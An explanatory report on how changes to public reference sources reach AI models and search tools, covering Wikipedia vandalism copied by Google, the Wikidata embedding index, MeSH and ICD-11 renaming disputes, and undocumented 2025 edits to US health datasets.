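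Google had the same problem in August 2026, and the timing is better documented. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* gives the sequence for 12 August. At 09:47 UTC an editor changed the Wikipedia article on Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to claim that he had been assassinated. A volunteer reverted the edit at 10:29. At 12:36, more than two hours later, a user posted a screenshot of Google's information panel showing a date of death. The panel still described Altman as the current chief executive, so its fields apparently did not all come from the same version of the article.

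*Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that other Wikipedia accounts restored the claim for a few minutes at a time until Wikipedia barred new accounts from editing the page. Google removed the date the same day. It said in a post that the date "was not a manual change by Google" and blamed vandalism of public sources (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*).

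### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose a bad edit is live for T hours and an assistant copies the store once every S hours. If the vandal doesn't know when the copying happens, the edit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cycle. The copy is made at one moment in every S hours, and the edit covers T of those hours, so as long as T is no longer than S,

chance of copying the error = T / S

The assistant then gives the false answer until the next copy, S hours later. With T = 2 and S = 24, the chance of this happening is 2/24, or 1 in 12, and the false answers last a full day.

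Multiplying the chance by the duration gives the average cost of a bad edit:

(T / S) × S = T

If a false edit stays on the wiki for two hours, an assistant that reads the wiki live gives false answers for two hours. An assistant that copies the wiki once a day misses the edit in eleven cases out of twelve and repeats it for 24 hours in the twelfth, which also averages two hours. Copying less often therefore concentrates false answers in fewer, longer incidents, like the "Indian" answer, without reducing their total duration on average.

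Fixing the copy by hand does reduce the total. If staff correct an error after three hours, the average falls to 1/12 × 3 hours, or 15 minutes, which is far better than live reading. This works well for famous people, because thousands of users see the mistake and some complain, but a wrong date for an obscure chemist may never be reported.

Wikipedia gets so many edits that an assistant could copy vandalism every day, even if the chance of copying any one bad edit is small. Poynter (2018) reports about 10 edits per second and a Wikimedia Foundation estimate that about 2.5% of daily edits are vandalism. At those rates, there are about 21,600 bad edits a day. If each stayed up for ten minutes, and an assistant copied all of Wikipedia once a day without filtering, it would copy about 150 of them daily.

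Google filters Wikipedia edits, and it told Poynter that more than 99.9% of those that appear in its panels are not vandalism. That rate is much better than Wikipedia's own, partly because volunteers revert many bad edits before anyone copies them.

The formula fails when a vandal knows when a device will read the page, because even an edit that lasts a few minutes can be enough. Griffin recalls a 2017 Burger King campaign that set off people's Google Home speakers, which then read aloud from the Wikipedia article on the Whopper. Somebody edited the article to list cyanide as an ingredient.

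### Waiting before copying

An assistant could copy only revisions that have stood unreverted for at least H hours. It would then never copy an edit that volunteers revert sooner than that. If an edit lasts longer, the period in which the assistant could copy it shrinks from T to T − H, and the chance of copying it falls to (T − H) / S. The table shows the effect of a six-hour wait on an assistant that copies once a day, a schedule chosen for illustration.

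| How long the bad edit stands | Chance of copying it with no wait | Chance with a six-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes, as with Altman | 1 in 34 | None |
| 2 hours | 1 in 12 | None |
| 10 hours | 5 in 12 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 week | Certain | Certain |

The last row corresponds to a real case. On 31 May 2018, Google listed "Nazism" among the ideologies of the California Republican Party. Poynter reported that someone had added the word to Wikipedia that day and that Google had copied it in the minute before another editor removed it. NDTV found that an anonymous user had made a similar edit on 24 May, which had stayed up for a week. The earlier edit is a much more likely source, and a six-hour wait would not have stopped it.

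Waiting also delays true changes. With a daily copy, a true change takes 12 hours on average to reach users, and 24 at most. A six-hour wait raises those figures to 18 and 30. Few people would mind a late update to a city's population, but after an election the assistant could name the wrong president for more than a day. A company could apply the wait only to facts that vandals tend to change and that do harm when false, such as whether someone has died.

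The software should recognise a return to an earlier version and accept it at once. If a revert has to wait six hours like any other edit, a bad version that has already been approved remains the newest approved one in the meantime, and the rule loses most of its benefit for such edits.

It also matters whether the waiting period applies to a whole page or to each fact. Altman's article had 22 edits on the day of the hoax, compared with five in the previous 12 days. If every edit to a page restarts the waiting period, a busy article may never qualify, and the copy falls behind when there is news. Wikidata stores facts as separate statements, so each fact can have its own waiting period.

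A waiting period can't make up for a lack of readers, though. Magnus Pharao Hansen, a researcher who had edited Wikipedia for about ten years, told Poynter that years can pass before anyone edits somebody else's article, so an edit that has stood for six hours may be one that nobody has looked at. Web pages are even harder to check, because most have no public edit history that a program could use to tell that a claim was withdrawn. That matters for Siri because the version Apple (2026) introduced in June answers questions from the web.

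### Wikidata's own index for language models

On 1 October 2025 the German Wikimedia chapter launched the Wikidata Embedding Project, which offers AI developers an indexed copy of Wikidata. The chapter built it with Jina AI, a Berlin search company, and DataStax, a database company owned by IBM. The index covers items that have at least one Wikipedia article. Wikidata's *Vector Database*, the project's documentation, gives the number of these items as about 30 million, out of the 119 million entries in Wikidata at launch. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, a 2026 request on Wikimedia's task tracker, gives it as about 23 million.

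The software first turns each item into text. The entry for the novelist Douglas Adams becomes a short description followed by a list of his occupations, notable works, date of birth and other details. The text keeps qualifiers such as start times, which the short queries that many programs send to Wikidata leave out. Long entries become several passages, each of which repeats the name and description. A Jina model then embeds every passage, with separate indexes for English, French, Arabic and German.

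Developers can search the index through a website or a programming interface. They can also connect a language model to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside tools. Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP* describes a connection that gives the model access to the live database and the query service as well as the embeddings, so the model can search for an item by meaning, then write a formal query for the facts.

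At launch, Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) listed "Always up to date" among the advantages. Wikidata itself was up to date, but the embeddings were made from a September 2024 copy that was already a year old. According to the Phabricator request, a new build on 17 July 2026 used a May 2026 copy, which was about seven months old by early December 2026.

In the arithmetic above, S was about 20 months. A two-hour act of vandalism would have had roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting into the index. If it got in, it would have stayed there until the next build. More frequent builds should be practical, since IBM's *Making open knowledge Gen-AI-ready* reports a 90% cut in build time.

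An old embedding does limited harm if developers follow the documentation, using the search to get an item's identifier and then fetching the current data from Wikidata. If a vandal had given Stan Lee a false date of death on the day of the copy, a search for him would still find the right item, and the follow-up request would return the corrected entry. Philippe Saadé, the project's manager, said at launch that an embedding captures the general idea of an item, so a small edit barely affects it.

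Edits therefore reach an AI system at two speeds. A changed fact arrives with the next request to Wikidata, but a change in what an item is about affects the search by meaning only after a rebuild. The project also runs a keyword search on live Wikidata and merges the two sets of results. An item created after the copy was made has no embedding, so only the keyword search could find it.

Likewise, when an administrator deletes an item, its embedding stays until the next build. A search may still return the item's identifier, but the request for current data should return nothing.

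A developer who skips the second step loses that protection. The project publishes its embeddings for bulk download on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, along with an expanded text version of the Wikidata copy. A program that answers from those files will repeat whatever they contained when they were downloaded, including statements that editors have since corrected or, in the case of private individuals, removed. Wikidata's volunteers can't change the downloaded copies, and the project's staff can only publish a newer version, which developers may not download.

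## MeSH and ICD-11: contested terms in medical vocabularies

Almost anyone can change a Wikidata entry, and objections come afterwards. In medical vocabularies, members of the public can only suggest a change. A small group inside one institution then decides on it, and everybody else gets the result in the next edition.

MeSH (Medical Subject Headings) is the list of terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to label biomedical articles by subject. Most people encounter it unknowingly through PubMed, the library's free search engine. Someone who searches for "heart attack" also gets papers that use only the term "myocardial infarction", because MeSH lists the two phrases as names for the same thing.

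ICD-11 is the 11th revision of the International Classification of Diseases, in which the World Health Organization (WHO) assigns codes to diseases, symptoms and causes of death. Their uses include patient records, death certificates, insurance decisions and the allocation of money for care (Rabheru, Byles and Kalache, 2022, *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11*). A badly chosen name in ICD-11 can affect what a government believes its citizens die of, whereas one in MeSH mainly affects which papers a search finds.

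### Who can change MeSH

MeSH arranges about 30,000 headings in trees that run from broad to narrow, and a search on a broad heading normally includes the narrower ones beneath it. Each heading has a permanent identifier, a definition called a scope note, a history note, and a set of entry terms, which are synonyms that lead searchers to it. One record can cover several closely related concepts, so "food insecurity" can share a record with "food security". The library also keeps more than 300,000 supplementary records, most of them for chemicals.

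Anyone can ask the National Library of Medicine to change Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) through its help desk. *User Suggestions for Medical Subject Headings* explains the request form, which needs little more than a description. Dan Cho, who leads MeSH content, recalled an anonymous request that simply told the library to add PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and the library added them.

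Cho described the next steps in a public question session, available as the National Library of Medicine's *NLM Office Hours* (2022). The library receives about 700 requests a year and works through them in seven batches. An analyst gathers evidence and drafts a recommendation, which goes to reviewers. At the time, the MeSH team had five full-time members, and 15 people from outside the team reviewed their work.

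The main test for a new heading is whether authors use the term. Analysts search PubMed for the phrase and its synonyms, and a term that appears in more than 100 article titles will usually become a heading. "Literary warrant trumps everything else," Cho said. A term below that threshold can get a supplementary record only if it belongs to a permitted type, such as a chemical or a disease. Someone who asked for "broccoli" would probably be referred to the agriculture department's library, unless they could point to a medically important ingredient.

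A librarian asked Cho whether the library would publish proposals it had not yet accepted. He said his team had discussed it and saw arguments on both sides, but was not doing so. By the next session, which the National Library of Medicine (2023) also transcribed, the library had started a running list of changes that reviewers had finished reviewing, months before the changes took effect. Outsiders can use the list to learn of changes in advance, but it leaves out rejected requests and the discussion behind accepted ones.

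The National Library of Medicine updates MeSH headings once a year, in an edition it releases in November or December, and updates supplementary records on working days throughout the year.

When the National Library of Medicine (NLM) renames a heading, it also replaces the old name on existing articles, which its *Introduction to MeSH* calls year-end processing. It usually doesn't relabel older articles when it adds a new concept. "Generative Artificial Intelligence" became a heading in the 2025 edition, according to the MSK Library at a New York cancer centre, so a search by that heading misses papers the NLM indexed before then.

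The library does make exceptions. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025* (2024) announced that indexers would apply the new label "Scoping Review" to suitable articles going back to 2020.

### The software that assigns the headings

By mid-2022 the library had switched to machine indexing, in which software reads an incoming article and assigns its MeSH headings. A member of the library's staff told the 2022 session that human indexers review an article when the software has too little data. The software can only choose from existing headings, so the people who edit MeSH also determine which ones it can assign to a new article.

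The switch to machine indexing has changed how Cho's team edits the vocabulary. A long list of headings was a burden on human indexers, but machines "don't complain as much", Cho said. His team had recently created separate headings for elbow, shoulder and knee injuries, so that each could hold the many named injuries of that joint as synonyms. Indexing had been missing those injuries. The team was also adding everyday phrases that nurses and hospitals use, such as "bowel movement". Cho also wanted the vocabulary to cover minority groups, because software trained on a list that omits them may handle papers about them badly.

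Other programs also read the vocabulary. In a 2020 survey of people who use MeSH as linked data, a quarter said they build tools around it. Cho counted 164 products outside the library that have to adjust when MeSH changes, and named Wikipedia and Wikidata among the organisations that use it.

### The librarians' letter of 2022

The 100-title test determines whether a concept gets a heading, but it offers much less guidance on what to call a group of people. In the 2022 edition, the library replaced "African Continental Ancestry Group" with "Blacks". Christian Minter, a former medical librarian, objected on Twitter to that heading and to "Health Disparity, Minority and Vulnerable Populations". Aidy Weeks then described how she and other members of the Latinx Caucus, a group within the Medical Library Association, had struggled to get suggestions about Hispanic terms to the MeSH team.

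Kelleen Maluski then led the drafting of an open letter, which the Medical Library Association (2022) published. Citing the American Medical Association's journal, the signatories wrote that "Black", as a racial identity, is an adjective and not a noun. They objected that the scope note recommended "Negro". They asked for "Black people" or a similar term, and for notes explaining that race is a social category and not a biological one.

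Most of the letter was about procedure. Librarians who had written in before said they got a bare acknowledgement or a reply that seemed scripted. They wanted the library to publish how it reaches decisions, who takes part and what qualifies them. They also asked it to check for bias in any algorithm that helps add or assign terms, to consult the public early, and to pay outside experts, including people from the communities concerned.

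More than 725 librarians signed the open letter. Dianne Babski, associate director for library operations at the National Library of Medicine, replied on 22 June 2022, and her reply appears in the Medical Library Association's *NLM Responds to Librarians’ Open Letter* (2022). She wrote that headings have to reflect the terminology of published studies, and that the 2022 changes brought MeSH closer to the race and ethnicity standards that the White House Office of Management and Budget sets for federal agencies. She acknowledged "unintentional results" and invited the signatories to a listening session eight days later.

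Maluski and Weeks answered that the federal standard says "Black or African American". This was a good reply, because the standard therefore could not explain the heading they had complained about. They added that their other requests concerned who takes part in decisions, which no terminology standard governs, and that eight days' notice would keep many people away.

The 2023 edition did move in the letter's direction. Cho told the January 2023 session that names of population groups now mostly ended in "people", as in "German people", and that his team had removed terms it considered derogatory. After the last batch had closed, an Australian librarians' association asked for a heading for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples and explained why the people concerned preferred that wording. The reviewers agreed to add the heading late.

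The library also began publishing downloadable reports of each year's changes. Not all of this resulted from the letter, since the multi-year project to align with federal standards was already under way.

The new names didn't satisfy everyone. At the 2023 session Naomi Bishop, who is Akimel O'odham, said that her community does not recognise itself in the name "Pima". She asked the library to consult tribes and hire Indigenous staff instead of entering one name for each nation and treating the work as done. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recap of January 18, 2023 MeSH NLM Office Hours Special Listening Session* (2023), the 131 attendees also wanted the library to measure whether its changes to terms work. Cho cited one such study. A year after the library added many headings about social determinants of health, the office that sponsored the project found that searches on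 the subject retrieved substantially more. Nobody at the session had comparable evidence for the population names.

### From "Pregnant Women" to "Pregnant People"

In January 2023, the year after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, another participant asked the library to replace the heading "spontaneous abortion" with "pregnancy loss" and to use more inclusive wording than "pregnant women". A library official replied that both terms were on the library's list for review. Cho hoped to finish the gender terms that year, but the change came in the 2025 edition, which the library's cataloguers adopted in December 2024.

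The successful request came from inside the library, whose working group on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in metadata had compared male and female terms to see whether MeSH treated them alike. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Use of 2025 MeSH in Cataloging* (2024) lists the requests that the library accepted. "Pregnant Women" became "Pregnant People", "Surrogate Mothers" became "Gestational Carriers", and "Paternal Death" and "Men's Health Services" became new headings. The library kept the heading "Breast Feeding" but added "Chestfeeding" as a synonym that leads to it.

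The pregnancy heading shows what the National Library of Medicine changes when it retires a name. The left column below comes from its old record, *Pregnant Women*, and the right column from its current one, *Pregnant People*.

| | Until 2024 | Since the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Pregnant Women | Pregnant People |
| Scope note begins | "Human females who are pregnant" | "Humans who are pregnant" |
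| Identifier | D037841 | D037841 |
| Place in the tree | Under "Women" | Under "Women" |
| Note of the former name | None needed | "Pregnant Women 2003-2024" |

The history note gives the years in which the old name was in force, and the record dates the new name to 11 June 2024, about six months before it took effect. The library kept "Pregnant Woman" and "Women, Pregnant" as entry terms. *Pregnant People*, the record in the Latin American version of the vocabulary, DeCS/MeSH, also lists "Pregnant Women" itself. A searcher who types the old name therefore still reaches the right heading, much as Wikidata keeps superseded values on the page under a lower rank.

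Besides changing the label, the library widened the definition, and the record now treats "Pregnant Woman" as a narrower concept inside "Pregnant People". The heading still sits under "Women" in the tree, so a search for "Women" also returns papers about all pregnant people. This placement is inconsistent with the wider definition, but it keeps older searches working.

The argument for the new name is that some people who become pregnant do not regard themselves as women, and a heading should cover everyone the papers under it are about. Keeping the old name as a synonym lets searchers continue to use it. The working group could also argue for consistency, since it was reviewing all the gendered terms together.

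Critics can cite the library's own rule against it. According to *Introduction to MeSH*, a new heading usually takes the expression that English-language authors use most. The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Pregnant Women* lists the ten most recent papers under the heading by its researchers. Seven have "pregnant women" in the title and none has "pregnant people". This suggests that "pregnant women" is more common, as most readers of medical journals would expect, but ten papers from one university, none later than 2023, can't settle the matter.

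However, the rule covers the choice of name for a new heading, and the library has departed from common usage before. It named the heading for long COVID "Post-Acute COVID-19 Syndrome" on the advice of government scientists, including Anthony Fauci. McGill Library's *What's New in MeSH* notes that the 2025 edition also replaced "peas" and "lettuce" with *Pisum sativum* and *Lactuca*. Few people objected to the change to *Lactuca*, so the dispute over "Pregnant People" is probably not about frequency of use.

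Another objection is that "women" is the clearer and more accurate word. The Trump administration took this view in January 2025, when it ordered agencies to write "sex" instead of "gender", as Fortune's *Judge tells CDC, FDA to restore webpages and data* reports. Catholic News Agency's *Federal government scrubs transgender language from websites* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention retitled a food advice page from "Pregnant People" to "Pregnant Women".

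The National Library of Medicine is a federal agency too, and foreign users worried that officials would alter MeSH in the same way. The library of the Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, could check because it keeps its own copy of PubMed, with records from 1995 onwards, and updates it weekly. Its *Statement from the University Library regarding PubMed and the political situation* (March 2025) reported no evidence of changes to the MeSH terms in PubMed's existing content. The 2026 edition of MeSH still has "Pregnant People". The MeSH browser already links to the 2027 edition, which is the next regular opportunity to rename the term.

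### "Old age" in ICD-11

WHO's own staff, rather than its critics, were the first to object to the old term for frailty in late life. ICD-10 called it "senility" (code R54), a word that had acquired an insulting sense. In ICD-11, WHO replaced it with "old age" (code MG2A), listed among the symptoms and findings not classified elsewhere. As with "Blacks" in MeSH, the new term caused more trouble than the old one.

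WHO also added XT9T, an extension code that a doctor can attach to a diagnosis to mark it as ageing-related. Its definition referred to "pathological processes". *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11*, an article on a website that supports research into slowing ageing, credits Daria Khaltourina of the International Longevity Alliance with prompting both codes. Researchers who want regulators and funders to treat ageing as a target for medicine saw the codes as a step forward.

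The "old age" code caused alarm in Brazil, where a Portuguese translation of ICD-11 came out in 2021 with an announcement that the country would adopt it from the beginning of 2022. The University of Oxford's *ICD-11 and an argument about “old age”*, by Emily Schuler, describes the campaign that began in June 2021. The International Longevity Centre in Brazil led it under a hashtag meaning "old age is not a disease". The Brazilian Society of Geriatrics and Gerontology joined, as did university researchers, newspapers and a committee of the national association of public defenders. The committee called the code a veiled form of aggression.

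The campaign's most specific argument was about death certificates. Alexandre Kalache, president of the longevity centre, and Carlos André Uehara, president of the geriatric society, made this argument in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*. By their figures, chronic disease after the age of 60 accounts for 75% of all deaths in Brazil. They argued that if doctors began to write "old age" for a patient of 80 who had died of heart disease, the death would be missing from the heart disease figures, which would weaken the case for prevention. Schuler adds that Brazil allowed old age on a certificate only as a contributing factor. The distortion Kalache and Uehara feared would therefore have required a change in national practice as well as a new code.

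Geriatricians elsewhere in the region had a similar complaint. In *Old age and the new ICD-11*, Cano-Gutierrez et al. present the position of the Latin American Academy of Medicine for Older Persons. They argue that for many people old age is not a health problem, and that a classification should name the loss of health instead.

ICD-11 has an online platform on which people outside WHO can file proposals. Kalache was one of the people who used it, and he later wrote the account of the dispute with Kiran Rabheru and Julie Byles, so its description of events comes from the winning side. The campaigners met WHO's ICD-11 committee in October 2021 and then filed a proposal with three possible replacements:

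- "Senescence" is a biological term for deterioration with age. Cells undergo it throughout life, and more of them do so as a person grows older.
- "Frailty" means a greater risk of illness because the body has less in reserve and copes less well with daily stresses. It predicts death well whatever a person's age, and doctors can sometimes reverse it.
- "Ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" uses an idea from WHO's own work on healthy ageing. Intrinsic capacity is all the physical and mental ability that a person can draw on.

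The campaign took about seven months to get the title changed. WHO set up a dedicated review and chose the phrase about intrinsic capacity. By 6 January 2022, days after ICD-11 came into effect, the longevity researcher David Sinclair was publicly complaining about the new title.

WHO kept the code but changed its meaning. Rabheru and colleagues report that WHO removed "old age" from the index as well as the title. If so, ICD-11 went further than MeSH usually does, because a clerk who finds "old age" on a certificate no longer has an index entry leading to a code. Doctors and families will continue to use the phrase, and the argument for keeping a retired term as a synonym is that it helps such people without endorsing the term.

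The January 2022 article on the longevity site says that WHO left the extension code XT9T unchanged. Later that year, Rabheru and colleagues wrote that WHO had replaced "pathological" with "biological" in the code's definition, so the article may predate the change.

Sinclair and four colleagues, including Alex Zhavoronkov, published a rebuttal, and Khaltourina and others published another under the same title, *Advanced pathological ageing should be represented in the ICD*. Their main point was that MG2A described a state of health, not chronological age. They wanted the classification to include biological ageing as a pathology so that companies would develop treatments for it. They considered this the opposite of ageism, because a doctor who can name an older patient's condition has a reason to treat it.

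Rabheru and colleagues accept part of this, writing that WHO never meant to call age a disease or to set a cut-off in years. But clerks and doctors apply a code by its title, and "old age" reads like a description of anyone over 65 or so. The new title avoids that misreading and still lets a doctor record a decline that has no other diagnosis. It does not call the decline pathological, the description that mattered most to Sinclair's side.

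How much they lost depends on how much new treatments need such a code. Schuler explains that companies need ICD codes to register drugs and therapies, and that people who hoped for investment in anti-ageing drugs had based that hope mainly on XT9T, which was kept.

### How the two procedures compare

| | MeSH | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change | Anyone, through the help desk | People outside WHO, through its online platform |
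| Who decides | The library, after committee review | WHO, after committee review |
| Openness | The library keeps pending requests private and lists finished changes in advance | Proposals go through a shared platform; the campaigners also met the committee |
| Published reasons | Reports list old and new names; some notices name the group behind a change | The fullest account of MG2A comes from the campaigners |
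| Time taken in the disputed case | Nearly two years from the public request | About seven months from the start of the campaign |
| Appeal | Write again, or attend a public session | File another proposal |

WHO acted faster than the National Library of Medicine, even though MeSH has a new edition every year and WHO revises the ICD in depth only every 10 to 15 years, according to Cano-Gutierrez et al. WHO was about to launch ICD-11 and faced an organised international campaign over one code, while "Pregnant Women" was one of many terms in a long internal review with no deadline. The Australian heading shows that the library can also act within weeks when a request is well argued and well timed.

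Neither institution gave much public explanation. Jagiellonian University's *2025 Zmiany w MeSH zbiorczo* (2025), a Polish compilation of the 2025 changes, lists the pregnancy heading's identifier, its two names and the type of change, but has no column for reasons. The cataloguing notice that mentions the working group gives a general aim but no argument about this particular heading. Rabheru and colleagues quote WHO as saying only that the "dialogue helped to find a way forward in this matter".

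People who disagreed with a decision had to take their case back to the body that had made it. The librarians sent their letter about the MeSH committee to the committee itself, and the Brazilian campaigners petitioned the organisation that had chosen "old age". Both groups got a hearing, but they had hundreds of signatures or a national campaign behind them. A single applicant can expect an e-mail with the outcome. Cho told the 2022 session that the library keeps unsuccessful requests indefinitely and sometimes returns to them.

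### What last year's edition gets wrong

The Oklahoma page that lists the ten papers is an old copy. It describes "Pregnant Women" as a current MeSH heading and gives the definition about "human females", which the library replaced in the 2025 edition. A chatbot that retrieved the page would have no indication that it was out of date.

Software that searches with MeSH can fail in less visible ways. Suppose an assistant for midwives uses the 2024 vocabulary but fetches articles from an up-to-date copy of PubMed's data. When asked about attitudes to vaccination, it looks for articles with the exact label "Pregnant Women". The library has replaced that label on old and new papers alike, so the assistant finds none and may report that no research exists. The labels would have matched if its copy of the articles had been as old as its vocabulary. PubMed's own search avoids the problem by following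 synonyms, and a program can avoid it by matching the identifier D037841, which did not change.

Other kinds of change cause different errors. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *NLM Classification 2026 Winter Edition Now Available* (2026) reports that the edition added 160 headings and changed 42. The table includes two of the edition's changes and two from the year before.

| What the library did | Error in a system with the previous edition |
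|---|---|
| Renamed "Depressive Disorder, Major" as "Major Depressive Disorder" (2026) | It looks for the old label and misses relabelled papers |
| Deleted "Dietary Patterns" in favour of "Diet" (2026) | It searches by a heading that the library has withdrawn |
| Added "Pregnancy-Related Death" (2025) | It cannot use the heading that now covers deaths during pregnancy |
| Moved "Maternal Death" out of the "Pregnancy Complications" branch (2025) | It still counts those papers as being about complications of pregnancy |

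A heading's move to another branch is the hardest change to notice, because searches that use the heading still run normally and return plausible results. At the 2023 session a librarian asked for a report of such moves, since they alter her saved searches without warning. Cho invited her to send in a request. Renamed and deleted headings are easier to catch. The MSK Library advises people with saved searches to open PubMed's advanced search page, where terms that no longer work are likely to appear in red.

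Even a system that updates promptly can be out of step for a few weeks, during which a program with the new names can miss articles that still have the old ones. For the 2025 edition, the library switched its vocabulary browser on 5 December 2024 and its catalogue on 9 December, but expected the relabelled articles only in mid-January. The gap was less predictable a year later. *MeSH and PubMed Baseline Release Scheduled for January 2026* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2025) announced that the relabelling was postponed to "early 2026", without giving a date. The NLM Technical Bulletin (2026) announced the new vocabulary files on 14 January and said the reports of changes would follow by 2 February.

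Matching by identifier works for the pregnancy heading but is not enough for ICD-11. MG2A meant "old age" in the Portuguese translation of 2021 and now means a decline in intrinsic capacity. If a program stores only the code and looks up the title later, it will show the new meaning on records that used the old one. If it stores the title, it will keep displaying "old age" as a WHO category. Few doctors can have used MG2A under its first title, because WHO changed it around when ICD-11 came into effect, but the same thing can happen to any code that keeps its number and changes its name. A program can tell the meanings apart if it stores the edition with each code.

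## US health datasets edited in 2025, mostly without a log entry

Each year, the National Library of Medicine publishes a list of the MeSH headings it has renamed. In early 2025, other US health agencies changed the wording of at least 114 published datasets and recorded nothing in the public change log for 99 of them. An assistant that answers health questions could easily retrieve these government files, although they were not part of a chatbot's store.

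### How two researchers found the edits

Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, reported the changes in "Data manipulation within the US Federal Government" (The Lancet, July 2025). Dolan (2025), in *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms*, describes how they chose their sample. They started with the dataset catalogues that the Open Government Data Act requires federal agencies to publish. They took every entry from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Veterans Affairs with a modification date between 20 January and 25 March 2025. Removing duplicates and files that agencies refresh at least monthly left 232 datasets.

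For each dataset, the researchers found an older copy, usually in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. They compared the old and new text with Microsoft Word's comparison tool, judged by hand whether each difference was routine or substantive, and then checked whether the agency had declared it in the dataset's change log.

They judged 114 of the 232 datasets (49%) to be substantially altered. In 106 of these, "gender" had been changed to "sex". In four, "social determinants of health" had been changed to "non-medical factors". One question about trials for post-traumatic stress disorder was changed from whether they were "gender diverse" to whether they included men and women. In 89 datasets the edit changed text that defines the data, such as a column heading, and in the other 25 it changed descriptions or tags.

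Only 15 of the 114 edited datasets had a note of the change. Galvin (2025) reports in *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown* that the logs of the others were still empty in early May.

One of the files, published in 2022, counts the veterans who used government health care in the 2021 fiscal year. It was unchanged until 5 March 2025, when someone replaced "Gender" with "Sex" in the title, the description and a column heading. The page showed the new modification date, but its log still read "No changes have been archived yet."

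### Labels and numbers

Freilich and Kesselheim compared only words, so their study can't show whether anyone also changed the figures. A researcher who downloaded one of the files before January 2025 could check that file by comparing its numbers with those in the current version.

Changing a column's label can mislead readers even if every number stays the same. Some people answer a question about sex differently from one about gender, so a column of answers about gender is mislabeled if its heading is "sex". An analyst who compares the file with an older one may see the ratio of men to women shift and be unable to tell whether the population, the question or the coding changed.

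The new label may also be better in some files. *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025) reports that the edit made the description more consistent in a quarter of the altered datasets, because the agency had already used "sex" elsewhere for the same data. Without a note from the agency, a reader can't easily tell a correction from a mistake.

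The 49% can't be generalized to all federal health data, because the sample contained only datasets with a recent modification date and many datasets had no archived copy to compare. The researchers couldn't check how often agencies made silent edits under earlier presidents, because many archives go back only a few years. The pace rose within the period, with 4% of the changes made in late January and 72% in March.

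### The executive order

No agency had explained the edits when the study came out. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that staff were carrying out Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. In it, Trump says he aims to protect women's rights and freedom of conscience, and he calls for "clear and accurate language" that treats sex as biological. He also writes that basing policy on truth is critical to scientific inquiry and to trust in government.

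The order requires agencies to use "sex" in place of "gender" and to remove messages that promote "gender ideology". Under its definition, "sex" is not a synonym for gender identity, so if a survey asked people for their gender identity, relabelling the answers as "sex" would be an error by the order's own standard.

The inference about motive is strong because the same word changed in 106 files within weeks of the order. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Minions Have Quietly Disappeared Most Federal Data on Gender Identity* (2026) also supports it, reporting that executive orders had affected more than 500 federal databases and that this order accounted for nearly three quarters of them.

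It is a weaker explanation of any single edit. *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* describes how the National Park Service took down climate plans for 92 parks in 2017. The removal alarmed scientists, but the plans came back once staff had made them meet accessibility rules. The same study found that political appointees do not always order such changes, and that some are a form of self-censorship. Agencies may have censored themselves in 2025 as well, because in at least 60 cases they removed data on sexual orientation, which the order does not cover.

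The order required each agency head to report to the President within 120 days, through the White House budget office, on the documents the agency had changed to comply. It did not require agencies to tell the people who use the data.

### Lawsuits and restored pages

Three lawsuits challenged how agencies carried out the order. They mainly concerned web pages and datasets that agencies had taken down, but one ruling also covered edits.

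On 29 January 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sent agencies a memo about removing material that promoted "gender ideology". HHS issued its own guidance, and staff had two days or less to comply. Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued in February, and Judge John D. Bates ordered the pages back online on 11 February. (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*)

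The agencies restored the pages with a disclaimer. KFF Health News' *HHS Will Restore Webpages With DEI* quotes the disclaimer, which calls any information that promotes gender ideology "extremely inaccurate" and says the department rejects the page. Bates later held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge it. A retrieval system that splits such a page into passages could separate the disclaimer from the medical advice.

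In his final ruling in July, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), Bates set aside the memo and the guidance. He ordered the agencies to restore the HHS pages and datasets that the plaintiffs relied on, and to reverse substantial edits to them, where the changes were made because of the memo or the guidance. The government had argued that losing would threaten its freedom to choose what to say. Bates answered that it "is free to say what it wants", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies’ Webpages, Data*, but has to follow the procedures Congress set. He refused a broader ban, so the administration may still write a lawful removal policy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge vacates Trump administration's removal of health web pages*.

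The plaintiffs listed 222 pages, and the agencies had to determine whether anyone had changed each one since 29 January because of the memo or the guidance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Final Compliance Report* (2025) reported on 12 December that the agencies had finished, five months after the plaintiffs' list was due, though a government shutdown took up part of that time. Doctors for America's *Federal Government Restores Access to Critical Public Health Data* (2025) puts the number of restored websites at 195. Staff had presumably left the other 27 alone or changed them for other reasons.

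It is unclear how many of the 114 relabelled datasets the ruling covered. The Department of Veterans Affairs was not a defendant, so the ruling did not apply to the file on veterans' health care. It also may not cover edits that staff made because of the executive order itself rather than the memo or the guidance.

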